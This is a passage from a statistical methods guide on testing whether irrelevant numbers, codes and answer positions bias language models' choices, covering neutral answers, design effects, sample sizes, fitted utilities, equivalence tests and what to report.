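A model may also express indifference by picking the option in the same position each time. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. So answering "A" in both orders probably meant that GPT-4o had no strong preference at $3,000.

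The same habit could hide a weak number effect in a forced-choice test with identical kettles, because a model might always answer "A" when it detects no difference. Allowing a "no preference" answer gives the model an alternative, but it also has a drawback.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of allowing neutral answers in 24 models. The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and chose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. Excluding those answers brought some models' value rankings closer to their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero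 or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained to build a ranking.

Dropping the neutral answers would be a mistake in the kettle experiment. If a model answers "no preference" in 960 of 1,000 trials, picks the higher number in 30 and the lower in 10, the higher number wins 75 percent of the clear choices. But there are only 40 clear choices, and the number effect over all 1,000 trials is 1 point. The safest plan is to run the experiment both with and without the neutral option and report all the answers.

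### Items the model hasn't seen

Using questions the model hasn't seen matters most for estimation tasks, because an anchor may barely shift a model's estimate if it already knows the answer. Before the main experiment, researchers should ask each question without an anchor and exclude those the model answers correctly. They can also publish a program that generates new questions, because later models may have read a fixed list during training.

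When a model chooses between products, a code or product name may already have associations that affect the choice. "Item 747" may suggest an aircraft, and a real kettle has a reputation and a usual price. Inventing the products avoids existing reputations and prices, and using many random codes makes the associations of any one code matter less.

Counterbalancing doesn't help with familiar content. In Ovcharov's test with the questions hidden, the model with almost no position preference chose the right answer most often, so something in the options evidently identified the right answer regardless of its position.

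### Counting pairs, not repeated answers

Something particular about 907 may bias a model's choices for or against it, so the unit of analysis should be the pair of options, not the single choice. Blumer and colleagues counted each of their 200 pairs once in their significance tests, even though each pair had produced up to 100 choices.

Survey researchers have a formula for the information lost through repetition, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to models:

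Design effect = 1 + (choices per pair − 1) × within-pair correlation

Effective number of choices = total choices / design effect

The within-pair correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between pairs. A repeated choice on the same pair adds as much information as a new pair when the correlation is 0, and none when it is 1, because every repeat then gives the same answer.

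*Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), ignoring such groups made standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 on average.

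The correlation can be much higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

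### How many pairs are enough?

The earlier figure of roughly 800 independent choices for detecting a 5-point number effect assumes 80 percent power, which means that 80 out of 100 such experiments would find the effect if it exists. For the usual two-sided 5 percent threshold, the calculation is:

Independent choices = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.5)²

This gives about 780 independent choices. With 20 choices per pair and a within-pair correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the researcher needs about 3,760 choices, or 188 pairs.

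Fewer repeats and more pairs would be cheaper. Each cell below gives the number of pairs, followed by the total number of choices:

| Choices per pair | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one in each order) | 470 pairs, 940 choices | 588 pairs, 1,176 choices |
| 20 | 188 pairs, 3,760 choices | 412 pairs, 8,240 choices |
| 100 | 163 pairs, 16,300 choices | 396 pairs, 39,600 choices |

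When a program generates the codes, new pairs are easy to make, so two choices per pair are usually best. More repeats help measure how consistent the model is on each pair, but they can't make up for a lack of pairs. With a correlation of 0.2, 4,000 choices about only ten pairs would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual statistical corrections become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups.

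The 0.2 is an assumption, and a small pilot study would give a better figure. Zhang and Martinez found high correlations, but the judgments they studied had right answers, so their results may not apply to identical kettles. In the experiment by Blumer and colleagues, differences between pairs of numbers accounted for 4 to 13 percent of the variation, which suggests a lower correlation for choices between numbers. The software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate the sample size and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pairs instead of single answers.

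The design effect doesn't apply when the same pairs appear with and without the statement that the codes are random, because each pair serves as its own control and differences between pairs largely cancel out. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing models that answered the same prompts. Correcting for the design effect in these comparisons would make the results look less certain than they are.

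After an experiment, the researcher can report the smallest effect it could have detected. With 40 pairs, 20 choices per pair and a correlation of 0.2, that effect is about 11 points. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports this figure for an experiment on programming models. The smallest detectable effect was 34.9 points and one measured effect was 27.6, so the paper concludes that an effect of that size "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

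### Numbers in a fitted ranking

If every outcome in a preference survey has a permanent code, the model's preference for certain codes becomes part of the outcomes' fitted utilities. Random codes scatter this error over the ranking, but codes that follow the order of a list are worse because they can favor a whole category. Suppose a survey numbers its outcomes from 1 to 500, with the first half about money and the second half about animals. A model that leans toward larger numbers would then seem to care more about animals. If the higher codes add 0.25 to the utility, as in the earlier example, an animal outcome would beat an equally valued money outcome in 60 percent of comparisons.

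The error can look much bigger when a researcher converts utilities into prices. If ten times as much money adds only 0.5 to an outcome's utility, overestimating the animals' utility by 0.25 makes them appear to be worth about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as much as they are.

Testing the ranking on new choices wouldn't reveal a distortion caused by permanent item codes, because the codes would influence the new choices in the same way. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and used them to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94 percent of the time on average. The outcomes in that study didn't have item codes, but a ranking distorted by such codes could predict just as well.

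The solution is to draw new codes for every comparison and add a term for them to the formula that Mazeika and colleagues use:

P(x beats y) = Φ[(μ of x − μ of y + c × d) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y)]

Here d is 1 if x has the higher code and −1 if y does, and the fit estimates c, the effect of having the higher code. A similar term can account for position. Including these terms also gives cleaner estimates of the utilities. If each item kept the same code throughout, the fit could hardly separate c from the utilities, so the researcher has to plan to vary the codes before collecting the data.

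### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the number has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To support the claim that any effect is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then show that the true effect probably lies within that range. The usual method, an equivalence test, checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls inside that range.

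Another experiment by Zhou and Ackerman shows the difference, though it wasn't about numbers. They promised each model that good work would lead to an outcome it had ranked high or low, and model judges compared the resulting texts. The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. If effects under 5 points don't matter, this is good evidence of no meaningful effect, because the interval lies between 45 and 55. If the limit is 3 points, the result is inconclusive, because the interval extends above 53.

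The data support the claim of no meaningful effect on average, but not for any of the four writing tasks taken separately. None of the four results differed significantly from 50 percent, but none of their intervals lay entirely between 45 and 55 either. The interval for translation, for example, ran from 43.1 to 52.8.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked that their method could detect an effect. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the resulting texts won 77 percent of the time. The kettle experiment needs a similar check, such as a pair in which one kettle leaks. If the model doesn't reliably choose the other kettle, finding no effect from item codes is only weak evidence that they don't influence its choices.

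If an irrelevant number has no true effect, an evaluation needs about 860 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is below 5 percentage points. With 20 choices per pair and a correlation of 0.2 between choices in the same pair, that is 206 pairs. Lowering the limit to 2 points raises the requirement to about 5,350 independent choices.

### What to report

A reader can judge whether a number influenced the result if the researchers report:

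- the full prompts, including where each number appeared and what they told the model about its origin;
- how they generated the numbers, and how many trials they ran in each combination of number, position and label;
- the model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting;
- the number of different pairs, wordings and repeats, and the within-pair correlation;
- the number effect and the position effect, with confidence intervals based on pairs;
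- how often the order changed the model's choice, and the results for each wording;
- the share of "no preference" answers, refusals and unusable replies;
- the smallest effect they decided beforehand would matter, and the smallest they could detect.
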